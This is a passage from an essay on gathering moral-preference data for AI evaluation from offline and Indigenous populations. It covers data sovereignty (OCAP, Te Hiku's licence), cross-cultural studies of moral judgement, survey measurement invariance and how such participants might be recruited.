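| OCAP: Ownership, Control, Access, Possession | First Nations in Canada, but not Inuit or Métis | The First Nation owns the answers, decides on their use, can consult them and holds the files |
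| San Code | San communities in South Africa | Researchers seek San approval first and treat people with respect, honesty, fairness and care |
| Te Hiku's *kaitiakitanga* (guardianship) licence | Language data that people entrust to Te Hiku | Contributors keep ownership, and uses such as discrimination are forbidden |

Possession is probably the hardest of these requirements for AI researchers to accept. A university could let a First Nation own the answers, approve every use and read them at any time, while keeping the only copy on its own server. That would not meet OCAP's possession requirement, because whoever holds a file can copy it.

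Researchers also can't apply one set of rules everywhere. Open Canada's *Canada Wants Sovereign AI. But Sovereign for Whom?* stresses that individual First Nations interpret OCAP according to their own protocols. It also argues that permission to collect information isn't permission to train an AI system on it. This distinction matters for preference data because a developer can use people's ratings to test one model and then to train the next.

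Deciding when researchers need collective consent is difficult. Suppose a Kayan office worker in Kuala Lumpur wants to tell researchers that she dislikes a chatbot's reply. It seems wrong to make her ask a council of elders first, especially if she has little contact with them. But if the researchers publish her answer as "the Kayan view", they are making a claim about people who never agreed to take part. One reasonable compromise is to let individuals speak for themselves, and to seek collective consent before asking about a community's norms or reporting results under its name.

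### Open benchmarks and community control

Researchers have a good reason to publish everything, because other people can then check their findings. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) compared 840 responses from three leading models with World Values Survey answers and found that the models lean towards individualism. All the materials needed to repeat the study are public, so anyone who doubts the finding can check the code. If a community keeps its questions and answers private, outsiders have to trust its report of how a model did.

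Some researchers also see little harm in reusing public data. *Prompt and circumstance* (2025) tested language models on a public dataset of texts in low-resource languages and argued that this raised no concerns about data sovereignty because other papers had already used the dataset. It accepted that in real fieldwork, researchers would need to consult the community before sending its data to a model. The Papa Reo project, which develops Māori language technology, takes a stricter view of public data. In a passage quoted by Willison (2023), it asks who gave the developers of OpenAI's speech recognition system the right to build on Indigenous data and release the result as open source. Earlier publication doesn't establish that right if nobody asked the speakers at the time.

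Another argument for openness is that knowledge will otherwise disappear. Chukura (2026), in *African cultures and languages deserve to be digitised*, writes that oral history is being lost as elders die, and that an AI system could give only a few short paragraphs about her people, the Shilluk of South Sudan. This loss is a strong reason to record elders soon, but not to share the recordings with everyone. Te Hiku has digitised more than 30 years of broadcasts, including about 1,000 hours of Māori speech, while keeping control of the recordings.

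Communities want control over their data partly because they have seen others profit from it. In Hill (2026), *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI’s grab for Indigenous knowledge*, Māori technologist Amber Craig warns that the value will leave the community if Māori keep giving data to companies that "don't care about us". Accuracy is also a concern. In *Rangatahi voices at the forefront of Aotearoa’s first Indigenous Tech Summit* (2026), author Sakura Kawakami Potaka-Dewes told Te Ao Māori News that big technology companies merge the dialects of different iwi into one standard Māori. An open benchmark with a single "Māori" answer could similarly hide differences between the norms of different iwi.

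The usual worry about community control is that it will leave researchers with hardly any data. *The Annotation Scarcity Paradox in Low-Resource NLP Evaluation* (2026) supports community governance but acknowledges that it takes time and trust, which limits how fast datasets can grow. But when Te Hiku asked for recordings under its licence, more than 2,500 people signed up in ten days and supplied over 300 hours of speech, according to NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*. NVIDIA has an interest in the story, since Te Hiku uses its software, and reading phrases aloud is less sensitive than giving moral opinions. Still, the licence doesn't seem to have deterred those volunteers much.

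Some of the conflict is also only apparent, because AI researchers already keep many test questions private so that models can't memorise the answers. A community could likewise keep its questions private, publish its methods and scores, and let an auditor it trusts inspect the rest. But testing a company's model normally means sending the questions to the company's servers. A community can avoid this by testing a model that runs on its own computers, though not every developer releases one.

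A community can hold a complete copy of its answers to a questionnaire and still have had no say in the questions. *Diversity and Neocolonialism in Big Data Research* (Helm, de Götzen and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar problem in a European-funded project with partners in countries including India, Mexico and Paraguay. The team found ways to avoid simply extracting data, but found paternalism far harder to escape. European partners had designed the studies, and the others had little or no budget except to carry them out.

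### When a community says no

If communities have a right to decide, some will decline, and researchers shouldn't treat this as a recruitment failure. They often object to whoever is asking. Michael Running Wolf, who works on AI for Native American languages, told Context, the Thomson Reuters Foundation's news site, that many communities refuse to work with a handful of large corporations. These communities might agree to a study run by people they trust.

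If a community refuses to take part, models will still answer questions about it from whatever outsiders have written. Refusing may also go against the wishes of some members. Potaka-Dewes, for example, wants young Māori to take part wherever people make decisions about AI. I don't think either point entitles a researcher to overrule a community's decision about its shared norms, but both are reasons to record who made the decision and to ask again later if the community is willing.

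Current datasets can easily lose the record of people's refusals to answer. In the Malaysian study, participants could skip any prompt that made them uncomfortable, which was right. But Chua and colleagues then removed every prompt without complete responses from all three raters. They kept 107 of the 371 prompts and don't say how many they removed for this reason. If people skipped the most sensitive prompts, the published data will make those subjects look less contentious than they are.

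Dataset authors can already report a community's absence in "datasheets" and "data statements", standard documents that explain what a dataset contains and who its speakers are. *The Generator-Eraser Paradox* (2026) describes these documents and proposes adding guidelines on community governance. A useful entry would distinguish communities that researchers never approached from those that didn't reply, declined, agreed with conditions or later withdrew. It would give the date, who decided and what they were asked to agree to. It should include the community's name and reasons only if the community wants them published, since some communities may not want even their refusal made public.

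Individual questions need a similar code, because "I may not discuss this with outsiders" is different from "I don't know", and neither is a neutral opinion. Researchers should leave the answer blank rather than fill it with the national average or a model's guess. They should also report how much of the target population the gap affects and make no claim about how well an AI system matches that community.

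## Do the missing populations judge differently?

A gap like this matters more if the missing people judge differently from the people in the dataset. Most of the evidence comes from anthropologists and psychologists who presented the same stories or games to villagers in several countries. They have found some large differences, but villagers in different places can differ from each other as much as from city dwellers in rich countries.

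### Does it matter whether someone meant harm?

In 2016, the anthropologist Clark Barrett and colleagues published a study in which 322 people from ten societies judged stories about people's actions. In one story, a man takes someone else's bag. In some versions he is stealing it, and in others he mistakes it for his own. Other stories concerned hitting someone, poisoning a community's water and eating a forbidden food. Participants rated how bad each act was, how much punishment it deserved and how much it would damage the person's reputation. The sites included Los Angeles, a Ukrainian village, a community of Himba herders in Namibia, and Yasawa in Fiji, where people live by fishing and gardening.

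People in Los Angeles and the Ukrainian village judged intentional harms much more harshly than accidents. The Himba and the Fijians judged the two about equally in most of the stories, and the other six societies fell in between.

Curtin, Barrett and colleagues (2020) sought to explain the pattern in *Kinship intensity and the use of mental states in moral judgment*. They combined each person's three ratings into one harshness score and measured the effect of intention in standard deviations, a unit based on how much the scores typically vary. Intended harms scored 1.80 standard deviations higher than accidents in the Ukrainian village, 1.35 higher in Los Angeles and only 0.08 higher in Yasawa.

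The researchers suspected that intention counts for less where kinship is more "intensive", meaning that people tend to live with extended family, marry cousins and belong to clans. If relatives largely decide whom a person deals with, that person has less to gain from judging people's motives when looking for a good partner. Arguing about motives may also threaten the peace in a group that nobody can easily leave. For each site, an ethnographer who knew it answered questions about nine features of kinship, and coders who didn't know the hypothesis turned the answers into a score.

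The coefficients that Curtin and colleagues report give these estimates of how much more harshly people judge an intended harm than an accident:

| Story | Kinship one standard deviation below average | Average kinship | One standard deviation above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | 1.47 | 0.94 | 0.41 |
| Hitting someone | 1.11 | 0.81 | 0.51 |
| Poisoning water | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.38 |
| Forbidden food | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.15 |

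In the first three stories, intention still affects people's judgments where kinship is intensive, but much less than where it is weak. For forbidden food, the effect of kinship could easily be due to chance. People in the societies with weak kinship hardly minded the act, so whether it was intentional could make little difference to their judgments.

The study supports the theory less strongly than its tiny p-values suggest. It has about 32 people per society and, more importantly, only ten societies. The statistical model lets societies differ in overall harshness, but it doesn't account for other reasons why one society might care more about intention than another. Curtin and colleagues also say that the Sursurunga of Papua New Guinea, who have some of the most intensive kinship in the sample, judged intended and accidental harms similarly, yet the paper reports a difference of 0.85, more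 than half the figure for Los Angeles. If that figure isn't a misprint, the Sursurunga are an exception to the theory.

Schooling is unlikely to explain the difference. Villagers in Yasawa typically spend nine years at school, while the Himba and the Hadza of Tanzania rarely spend more than two or three, yet Curtin and colleagues report that the Yasawans paid less attention to intention than either group. Illiteracy keeps many people out of online studies, but it seems to be a poor predictor of who will judge accidents harshly.

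Curtin and colleagues also searched older ethnographies of 146 societies for rules that punish accidents about as severely as deliberate harm. The ethnographies had enough information on only 38 societies. Of these, 16 clearly had such rules, 12 clearly didn't and 10 were in between. In one Moroccan case, a man accidentally killed a boy while circumcising him. The ethnographer thought the man would have been killed if the local ruler hadn't set a payment of 500 dollars instead. Most of the cases involved a death, so they may not show how people judged smaller harms. The ethnographies are also too old to show how Moroccans judge accidents now.

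People who punish accidents can still understand that nobody meant to cause them. In *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, Astuti and Bloch (2015) describe how people in Madagascar expect incest to bring catastrophe even when the couple didn't know they were related. The whole community has to repair the damage, even though people understand that the couple acted in ignorance. Curtin and colleagues describe research in Fiji in which villagers gave more weight to intention after a task that prompted them to think about thoughts.

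People in rich countries also disregard intention at times. In *Mental states*, a recent review of this research, Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues (2026) point out that English civil law can hold a learner driver to the standard of a qualified one. They conclude that people in different cultures adjust a shared way of judging and don't have fundamentally different kinds of minds. Barrett and Saxe (2021) similarly argue in *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?* that people everywhere judge by actions and outcomes alone in some contexts.

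Some expected differences have also failed to appear. Early studies suggested that intention matters less when an act is disgusting, so cultures that care a lot about purity might have judged differently. Kupfer and colleagues report that the effect disappears when participants get the same information about intention for both disgusting and other acts, even in Iran, where purity norms are strong.

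### Killing one person to save five

In the best-known version of the trolley problem, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. A bystander can pull a switch to send it down another track, where it will kill one person. In a second version, he can save the five only by pushing a large man off a footbridge into its path. In a third, the switch sends the trolley onto a track that loops back towards the five, and it stops only because it hits the one person on that track.

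For *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (2020), Awad, Dsouza and colleagues collected answers to all three from 70,000 visitors to the Moral Machine website. In every country, people were most willing to sacrifice one person with the simple switch (81% on average), less willing with the loop (72%) and least willing on the footbridge (51%). Overall support varied a lot between countries. It was lower in China and Japan than in the United States, for example, and generally lower where people have less freedom to choose new friends and partners. Awad and colleagues suggest that people in those places may be more careful to avoid opinions that make them seem untrustworthy.

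None of the 42 countries is in Africa or Central Asia. The sample also poorly represents people who are offline or have little schooling. Of the roughly 20,000 participants who answered an optional survey about themselves, 75% were men, 75% were under 32 and 73% had been to college. Awad and colleagues acknowledge these problems but call their data the best existing evidence that the order is universal. Even so, an order shared by young, educated internet users in 42 countries could partly reflect what those users have in common.

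Studies in two small farming communities show how much support for sacrificing one person can vary. In *Trolley Dilemma in Papua*, Piotr Sorokowski and colleagues (2020) presented a version of the trolley problem to the Yali, who grow crops in the highlands of Indonesian Papua. The Yali rarely chose to sacrifice one person. According to Winking and Koster (2021), in *Small-scale utilitarianism*, the Yali did so at a lower rate than any previously reported.

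Yali participants said they feared revenge by the man's relatives if they sacrificed him to save five others, as Michał Białek, one of the researchers, explained in PsyPost's *Yali horticulturalists in Papua are less willing to sacrifice one person* (2021). The relatives might attack the person who acted, his family or even the whole village. If five people die in an accident, there may be nobody to blame, but killing one person could start a series of killings. Someone who refuses for this reason may care about saving lives as much as someone who agrees, so the Yali's reluctance doesn't necessarily show that they have an unusually strict rule against killing.

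Winking and Koster found the opposite in a village of about 350 Mayangna and Miskito people in Nicaragua, who also grow most of their own food. In their first study, 95 adults said what they would do in one or two stories. About 94% said they would pull the switch, and 78% said they would push the man. In versions with a cattle stampede, about 94% said they would close a gate to redirect the cattle towards one man, and 62% said they would push a man into the cattle's path.

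In a second study, 120 adults rated the decision to sacrifice one person, and in each of eight stories at least 60% called it good or very good. Many explained why without being asked. One said that five deaths would mean a lot of work burying people, and another that the Mayangna are few and can't afford to lose five. An elderly participant said that a victim's family would try to kill the person responsible, as the Yali had, but added, "he still saved the five."

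The Nicaraguan villagers also made no clear distinction between causing a death and allowing one. They judged a man who called someone into the path of a truck about the same as a man who failed to warn someone about the truck. An earlier study in a Maya community in Mexico also found no clear distinction, but people there thought both acts were equally bad, while the Nicaraguans thought they were equally good.

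The exact percentages are less reliable than they look. Among the 47 people who took part in both rounds of the first study, the share refusing to act rose from 8.5% to 27.7%. Many of them heard a different story the second time, which may explain some of the change. But that 19-point shift is larger than the 13-point difference between the village's result and Awad and colleagues' average for the switch dilemma. The second study also found high support for sacrifice, so the villagers probably do accept it more than most people do, but it is hard to say how much more.

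The online average lies between the averages for the Yali and the Nicaraguan villagers, so leaving out villages like these could make an estimate too high or too low. If a benchmark combined the two groups as "small-scale societies", their average might match that of internet users, and readers might wrongly conclude that leaving out such societies makes no difference.

### Shared values and different priorities

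Some researchers see much more agreement. In *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) argue that morality is a set of solutions to problems of cooperation. If so, people everywhere should consider certain kinds of cooperation good, such as helping relatives, helping one's group and returning favours. They checked this prediction against descriptions of 60 societies from more than 600 ethnographic sources. Curry told Quartz that "everyone everywhere shares a common moral code" (*The seven moral rules that supposedly unite humanity*).

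This evidence can include oral-tradition communities that no website reaches, so it is in one way a better test of universality than the trolley study. But an ethnography contains what an outsider noticed and chose to write down. It may record that people praise a man who helps his brother without showing how many people praise him, or what they think when helping the brother means cheating a neighbour.

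Other studies point to agreement. The supplement to Curry and colleagues' paper lists earlier research in India, Indonesia, Iran, Italy, the United States and Yugoslavia that found a general consensus on how far people should tolerate particular antisocial acts and how severely the state should punish them. *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies* reports that people in five small-scale and two large-scale societies condemned a wrong less if it happened far away or long ago, or if a local authority approved of it. Urban Americans did this at least as much as people in several of the small-scale societies, according to ProSocial World's *Are large scale societies outliers when it comes to core elements*.

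People can agree that two things are good but disagree about what to do when they conflict. For example, nearly everyone may agree that people should help relatives and that employers should treat applicants fairly, yet disagree about whether a manager should hire her cousin or a better-qualified stranger. Curtin and colleagues cite earlier findings that people from societies with intensive kinship are more inclined to favour family members for jobs and more willing to lie for a friend in court. People can answer this way without valuing honesty less in general.

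In a hypothetical country, 95% of both online and offline people say that helping relatives is good, and 95% of both groups say that fair hiring is good. But 80% of the online group would hire a stranger over a relative, compared with 40% of the offline group. A test of each value separately would find no difference between the groups. If 60% of the country is offline, an online sample would overstate support for hiring the stranger by 24 points.

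Tests of AI systems often involve conflicts between values. In the CultureLens question about a colleague's flawed project plan, the model has to choose between being direct and sparing his feelings. Evidence that everyone values honesty and kindness gives little guidance on the right answer in Chad.

What a test measures also matters. If people everywhere rank the sacrifices in the order the trolley study found, a test of only which of two sacrifices is worse would lose little by leaving countries out. But to measure what share of people would accept each sacrifice, a test needs answers from people in those countries.

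### How much people in one place differ

Researchers can exaggerate the differences between societies if they ignore how people vary within them. In the analysis by Curtin and colleagues, overall harshness varied more between societies (standard deviation 0.42) than between people in the same society (0.26), after allowing for kinship and the type of story. This comparison doesn't measure how much people in the same society disagree about intention. Each sample also came from a single site, such as one Ukrainian village, so it leaves out most of the variation within a country.

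The effect of intention also varied a lot between stories. At average kinship, intention mattered about 0.34 standard deviations less for poisoned water than for a stolen bag. Across all four stories, the effect of intention was about 0.30 smaller in a society one standard deviation above average in kinship than in an average one. A researcher who tested one society with the bag and another with the water could easily mistake a difference between the stories for a difference between cultures.

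National averages can hide differences between peoples within a country. In a study in Fiji, Curtin and colleagues found that Indigenous Fijians were less likely than Indo-Fijians, whose ancestors came from India, to predict someone's actions from that person's mistaken beliefs. Many Indigenous Fijians follow norms against guessing what others think, which neither Indo-Fijians nor North Americans share. The task tested predictions, not moral judgements, but a single "Fijian" answer would misrepresent at least one of the two groups.

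Adding countries may reveal little if researchers recruit the same kind of people in each. Virtually all participants in earlier economic experiments around the world were university students, and students in different countries differed only modestly. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues ran similar experiments in 15 small-scale societies and found much more variation (*"Economic man" in cross-cultural perspective*, 2005).

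### From villages to the rest of the missing

Henrich and colleagues worked with three groups of foragers, six of slash-and-burn farmers, four of nomadic herders and two of other small-scale farmers, in 12 countries. One of their experiments was the ultimatum game, in which a player receives some money and offers part of it to a second player. If the second player rejects the offer, neither gets anything. If both cared only about money, the second player would accept any offer, so the first would offer as little as possible. Students' offers usually average 40% to 45%, and students reject offers of 20% about half the time.

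The assumption that people are purely selfish didn't fit behaviour in any of the 15 societies. Players tended to be more generous and cooperative in societies that relied more on markets, and in those where working together brought greater benefits in daily life. Age, sex and wealth didn't consistently explain how individuals played. The games measure what people do with real money, so they are only indirect evidence of what people consider fair. Someone may offer 30% because she thinks the other player will accept it, while believing that half would be fairer.

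These results are weak evidence that all missing people judge differently, because few of the missing live like the people studied. There are probably no more than a few million hunter-gatherers worldwide, while 2 billion people are offline. Roughly half of all offline people live in towns and cities, judging by ITU's urban and rural figures. Many of the others farm for a living and sell part of what they grow. The African countries missing from both the World Values Survey and CultureLens also have large cities, such as Accra and Kinshasa.

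The theories behind the village studies don't predict that foragers will differ most, either. Mobile hunter-gatherers often have wide networks of friends and relatives and fairly low kinship intensity. According to Curtin and colleagues, kinship tended to become more intensive when people settled down to farm and needed to defend land. If they are right, a forager may judge accidents more like someone in Los Angeles than a farmer from a village of large clans would.

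A person can also resemble internet users on one question and differ on another. A market trader in Bamako, Mali, buys and sells all day, so Henrich and colleagues' results suggest that she might play the ultimatum game much as students do. But if she lives with her husband's extended family and her relatives marry their cousins, Curtin and colleagues' theory predicts that she will give less weight to intention when someone causes harm. Researchers would still need to ask her, especially since both predictions rest on patterns across 15 societies or fewer.

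Most of these studies also make the wrong comparison for estimating coverage error, because they compare villagers in Fiji or Nicaragua with people in Los Angeles or visitors to a website rather than with internet users in the same country. The trader's answers may differ from those of an office worker in Los Angeles but match those of a Malian student on an online panel.

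## Do questions written elsewhere work in these populations?

Researchers could ask the trader in Bamako the same questions that a Malian student has answered online. Comparing their answers would require measurement invariance, meaning the questions measure the same thing in the same way for both people. The best tests of this among people with little schooling come from studies of personality and generosity, and many of the questions did badly.

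### Same structure, same loadings, same intercepts

EMERGE, a catalogue of survey measures, lists a version of the World Values Survey's ten-point "justifiable" question in which an interviewer reads out 14 actions, including avoiding a fare on public transport, cheating on taxes and accepting a bribe. Suppose researchers treat these three answers as signs of one underlying attitude, tolerance of dishonesty. The usual model of each answer is:

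answer = intercept + loading × tolerance + random error

Here, average tolerance is zero. The *loading* is how much the answer rises when tolerance rises by one unit. The *intercept*, as *Testing for intersectional measurement invariance with the alignment method* defines it, is the expected answer of someone with average tolerance. Researchers usually check for invariance in three steps, which *Societal individualism–collectivism and uncertainty avoidance as cultural moderators* sets out:

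| Step | What must match between groups | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which questions belong together | Only the general structure of the answers |
| Metric | The loadings as well | Relationships, such as how steeply tolerance falls with age |
| Scalar | The intercepts as well | Average levels of tolerance |

The structure would differ if villagers saw a bus fare as a private matter between passenger and driver, so that their answers about fares were unrelated to their answers about bribes. The loadings would differ if one extra unit of tolerance raised the bribery answer by a full point in the capital but by only 0.3 in a village, perhaps because villagers didn't like to admit tolerating bribes to a stranger. A real difference in tolerance between young and old villagers would then look less than a third as large as the same difference in the capital.

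Differences in intercepts are the easiest to mistake for differences in values. If village drivers let regular passengers ride free when money is short, a villager with average tolerance might answer 5 where an equally tolerant person in the capital answers 2. Anyone comparing the averages would conclude that villagers are more dishonest.

*Can We Compare Attitudes Towards Crime Around the World?* reports the first test of all three steps for a three-part scale of morally debatable behaviour, using data from 44 countries in the survey's seventh wave. But many AI studies compare one question at a time. A single question's intercept can still differ between groups, but researchers can't test for this with that question alone, because the tests depend on how answers to several questions vary together.

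### A personality test among the Tsimane

The five-factor model is a widely accepted description of personality. In this model, people's answers to dozens of questions about themselves fall into five groups: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness. Psychologists have found this pattern in more than 50 societies, but mostly among literate city dwellers, and often students.

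In *How Universal Is the Big Five?*, Gurven, von Rueden and colleagues (2013) tested the personality model among the Tsimane, who farm, hunt and fish in lowland Bolivia. Bilingual speakers translated the questionnaire into Tsimane, and another translator translated it back into Spanish as a check. A Tsimane assistant then read 43 statements aloud, in private, to 632 adults who averaged 1.2 years of schooling. Drawings illustrated each point on the five-point scale, and participants had to show that they understood the scale before they began.

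The Tsimane's answers didn't fall into the five expected groups. Their match with the pattern of American students' answers averaged 0.62, where 1 is a perfect match and 0.90 is the usual benchmark. Dropping the statements that described the opposite of a trait, such as "is shy" for extraversion, raised the average only to 0.76. When 430 adults rated their spouses instead of themselves, the average was 0.56. People who had been to school matched the American pattern no better than people who hadn't, though few had much schooling.

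Gurven and colleagues suggest that Tsimane personality may really have a different structure, with two main traits, sociability and industriousness. Van der Linden, Dunkel and colleagues (2018), in *How Universal Is the General Factor of Personality?*, reanalysed the data and argued for a single general trait of social effectiveness. Whoever is right, the questionnaire fails at the configural step. A researcher could still calculate an "openness" score for every Tsimane adult, but it wouldn't mean the same thing as an American's score.

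### At the door and online

The Tsimane are a small and unusual population, but Laajaj, Macours and colleagues (2019), in *Challenges to capture the big five personality traits in non-WEIRD populations*, found similar problems in 29 surveys of 94,751 people in 23 low- and middle-income countries. Interviewers asked the questions face to face in most of them. The researchers compared these results with those of 198,356 people from 14 of the countries who had taken a personality test on a website. The table shows how well the answers to the same 15 questions matched the American pattern:

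| Country | Household survey | Website |
|---|---|---|
| Ghana | 0.68 | 0.97 |
| Kenya | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| Vietnam | 0.69 | 0.98 |
| Colombia | 0.72 | 0.97 |
| Bolivia | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| Sri Lanka | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| Average of all 14 countries | 0.73 | 0.90 |

In most countries, though not Sri Lanka, the questions worked much better online. National culture can't easily explain this, because both groups came from the same countries. In Bolivia, the match was 0.94 for website visitors, 0.84 for the mainly urban household survey and 0.62 for the Tsimane. The Tsimane figure is only roughly comparable because that study used more questions.

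Online respondents don't represent the rest of their country well, even for testing a questionnaire. A set of questions could do very well in a pilot study on a Ghanaian online panel and still work badly in most Ghanaian homes.

Matching the two groups by education might not help either. In the website sample, 81% had been to college, compared with 25% in the household surveys. But when Laajaj and colleagues kept only the survey respondents with some college education, the average match stayed at 0.73. The website visitors had also chosen to take the test, which gave them immediate feedback about their personality, and they took it without an interviewer. To test the interviewer's effect, the researchers had some of 330 Colombian farmers answer face to face and the rest on paper. The paper answers were slightly better on every measure, but the differences could have been due to chance, and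 both groups did worse than the website visitors. No single cause seems to explain the whole gap.

These problems can lead to wrong conclusions about people. In the United States, conscientiousness is one of the better predictors of earnings, but it didn't significantly predict income in 10 of the 14 countries. The questions may have failed to measure conscientiousness there, but someone could conclude that being organised and hard-working doesn't raise incomes in poor countries.

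Personality tests are only indirect evidence of how well moral questions work. But *The Big Five and Big Two personality factors in Mongolia* cites earlier research in which a leading model of values also fitted less well in less developed societies. The paper also describes more encouraging results from a short personality questionnaire given to nearly representative national samples in 19 countries. The structure held well across countries and the loadings held acceptably, but the intercepts didn't fully match, so researchers could compare relationships between variables more safely than national averages.

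### Giving rice to friends in Bangladesh

Experiments can fail in the same way. Daniel Hruschka of Arizona State University and his colleagues wanted to know whether villagers in Bangladesh would give up more rice for people they felt close to. The standard method asks participants to imagine a list of 100 people, from their closest friend to their most distant acquaintance, and decide how much they would give up for people at various points on it. According to ASU News' *Social scientists’ methods don’t always translate well between cultures* (2018), this confused the villagers. The team also tried overlapping circles, and baskets placed from left to right, but neither worked. Over four field seasons, they developed a version in which villagers put photographs of their neighbours into a line of baskets leading away from them.

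In *Generalizability is not optional* (2019), Tiokhin, Hackman and colleagues used an adapted procedure with 200 villagers in Bangladesh, 44 in Indonesia and 40 American students. The students gave more to people they felt closer to, as participants had in over 50 earlier studies. The villagers in both countries didn't, though they gave less to people they considered less needy than themselves. Since the students produced the usual result with the adapted procedure, the villagers' answers probably reflect a real difference in behaviour.

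The usual way of cleaning the data could have hidden this difference. For each recipient, participants chose six times between giving a fixed amount and keeping an amount that varied. Researchers expect people to switch from giving to keeping only once as the amount they could keep rises, and often exclude those who go back and forth. Among participants who gave anything, 80% in Bangladesh and 100% in Indonesia went back and forth for at least one recipient. They may have treated the six choices as parts of one decision, giving in some and keeping in others. Tiokhin and colleagues found no sign that these people had misunderstood the task, so they averaged the choices instead of excluding anyone. An AI preference study that excludes raters for inconsistent answers could easily lose the people whose answers are most needed.

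### Why the questions fail

Some people tend to agree with whatever an interviewer reads out. In the surveys that Laajaj and colleagues studied, this was more common among people with weaker reading skills. The researchers found 17 cases in which answers to one question tended to contradict answers to others about the same trait, but only one after they corrected for this tendency to agree. But the Tsimane agreed too readily about as often as Germans with little schooling, and correcting for it didn't improve their results. The problem may be worse in AI studies that ask whether each response is acceptable than in studies that make people choose between two, because someone can say yes to every response.

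Rating scales can also cause trouble, even after people have learned to use them. In Gurven and colleagues' experience, asking a Tsimane man to rate how often he hunts from 1 to 7 causes more confusion than asking on how many of the past seven days he went hunting. A question like "How justifiable is divorce, from 1 to 10?" is harder to replace with a concrete one.

Hypothetical questions may be another obstacle. The Bangladeshi villagers did better with photographs of real neighbours than with an imagined list, and someone could reasonably dismiss a story about a runaway trolley as pointless. But the villagers in Nicaragua answered questions about such stories and often volunteered their reasons, so researchers shouldn't assume that people with little schooling will reject hypothetical questions.

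Participants may also not know what the researcher expects. *Navigating cross-cultural research* describes a test in which a researcher secretly marks a child's forehead and checks whether the child notices the mark in a mirror and removes it. In Western countries, children usually pass by 18 months. When researchers ran the test elsewhere, only 2 of 82 children aged one to six passed. It is hard to believe that nearly all the others failed to recognise themselves. Some may have seen the mark and not realised they were supposed to remove it.

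An interviewer's presence can also change answers. In the 14 standardised surveys that Laajaj and colleagues examined, differences between interviewers accounted for an average of 5.3% of the variation in answers, and up to 25% in some regions. Some of this could be because interviewers worked in different places. But when the researchers assigned interviewers at random, the figure was still 9% in Kenya and 3% in Colombia. The effect could be larger for moral questions, such as whether a man can be justified in beating his wife, because people may care more about what the interviewer thinks of their answer.

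Finally, a question may use a concept that people don't have a word for, or that they understand differently. The Tsimane language has no word for "art" or "enthusiasm", so the translators described them. They dropped "has an active imagination" because they couldn't find a wording that people understood consistently. They translated "reserved", but the Tsimane may have understood it as modest rather than quiet. Sharing a language doesn't always solve this problem. *Using Anchoring Vignettes to Adjust Self-Reported Personality* cites a comparison of Americans and Filipinos in which almost 40% of the questions worked differently in the two groups, although both answered in English.

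A questionnaire can also leave out concepts that matter locally. Gurven and colleagues mention research in China that identified a personality trait of "tradition", separate from the usual five. The 14 actions in the "justifiable" question include claiming government benefits dishonestly, but not refusing to share food or neglecting a relative. In a village with no benefits office but strict rules about sharing meat, people could answer every question without the survey covering the rules they argue about most.

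### How much does a failed test matter?

Some survey researchers think invariance tests set the wrong standard. Christian Welzel, who helped create the Inglehart–Welzel map, has defended its self-expression scale against them. Rudnev (2016), in *Is measurement invariance just a nonsense?*, writes that when he tested the scale, the countries differed so much that his statistical models couldn't reach a solution. In a response that Rudnev (2016) published as *Christian Welzel addresses my criticism*, Welzel argues that it matters more whether a scale relates to other things as theory predicts. For example, a researcher might check whether countries with higher self-expression scores are more democratic.

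Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2023), in *Non-invariance?*, add that a scale with fixed ends can fail the tests for purely arithmetical reasons. If 95% of people in one country choose 1 for bribery, the bribery answers hardly vary, so they can't be closely related to answers about taxes. In a country where people use the whole scale, the two sets of answers may be closely related. The loadings will then differ even if everyone understood both questions the same way.

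In *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues reply that several of these arguments are conceptually and statistically wrong. For instance, they object to treating a value scale as simply the sum of its parts, which would mean that the answers needn't be related to each other. Fischer, Karl and colleagues (2023) argue that a scale can show evidence of validity and still be systematically biased, in *Evidence of Validity Does not Rule out Systematic Bias*. Welzel and his colleagues stood by their position in *Against the Mainstream* and offer a mathematical proof that differences in group averages can cause a scale to fail.

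The arithmetical argument is a good reason not to treat every failed test as proof that people misunderstood the questions. But checking a scale against other facts about countries is a weak safeguard for the missing populations. If a scale gives scores that are too low in countries where people have little schooling, and those countries also tend to be less democratic, the error will make the expected relationship between scores and democracy look stronger.

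How much of this matters to an AI developer depends on what she wants to claim. If she only wants to predict how Malians will answer an interviewer's question, the question doesn't have to work the same way in France. But her model will have to reproduce the effects of interviewers and misunderstood words as well as people's opinions. If she wants to claim that the model fits French values better than Malian ones, she needs evidence that the questions measure the same thing in both countries.

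Giving an existing questionnaire to more people can therefore produce answers that don't reflect comparable judgements. Suppose interviewers put the bribery question to 1,000 offline villagers, whose average answer is 3, while internet users in the same country average 5. The formula for coverage error would count the two-point gap as a difference of opinion, although some or all of it could come from the question or the interviewer. Interviewing more villagers wouldn't show how much of the gap reflected a difference of opinion.

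## What would recruiting them require?

To tell real differences of opinion from the effects of faulty questions, researchers would need offline villagers to help from the start with choosing the topics, testing the wording and explaining the results. Several projects in India and Africa have tried parts of this, but none has asked a random sample of offline people what they think is right.

### One study from start to finish

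To learn how Dagbani speakers in the villages of northern Ghana judge everyday conduct, researchers would start by visiting chiefs, women's groups and any association that represents the villages, before settling the questions or the budget. Together they would agree which subjects are off limits, who will keep the recordings and what happens if a village declines.

Recruitment depends a lot on who approaches potential contributors. *The Human Labour of Data Work* (Hall, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) describes the making of World Wide Dishes, a collection of 765 dishes from 106 countries and the customs around them. The project relied on "community ambassadors", who recruited people from their own regions and helped them contribute. One ambassador repeatedly posted appeals on social media, got fewer contributions than hoped, and started asking people individually.

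But ambassadors tend to know people like themselves, and a few enthusiasts can supply most of a country's data. On the project's leaderboard, four people contributed all 85 dishes from Algeria, and one person contributed all 33 from the Philippines. In Ghana, ambassadors should therefore introduce the team, but the team should select interviewees at random.

To choose participants, the researchers start with a gridded population map and ask drivers, herders and health workers about settlements it misses. They then randomly select map squares, households and one adult per household, as in an ordinary household survey. The interviewer asks whether the person has used the internet recently and can read a short sentence aloud. These questions take about a minute, and without them nobody can later tell whether the study reached offline or non-literate people.

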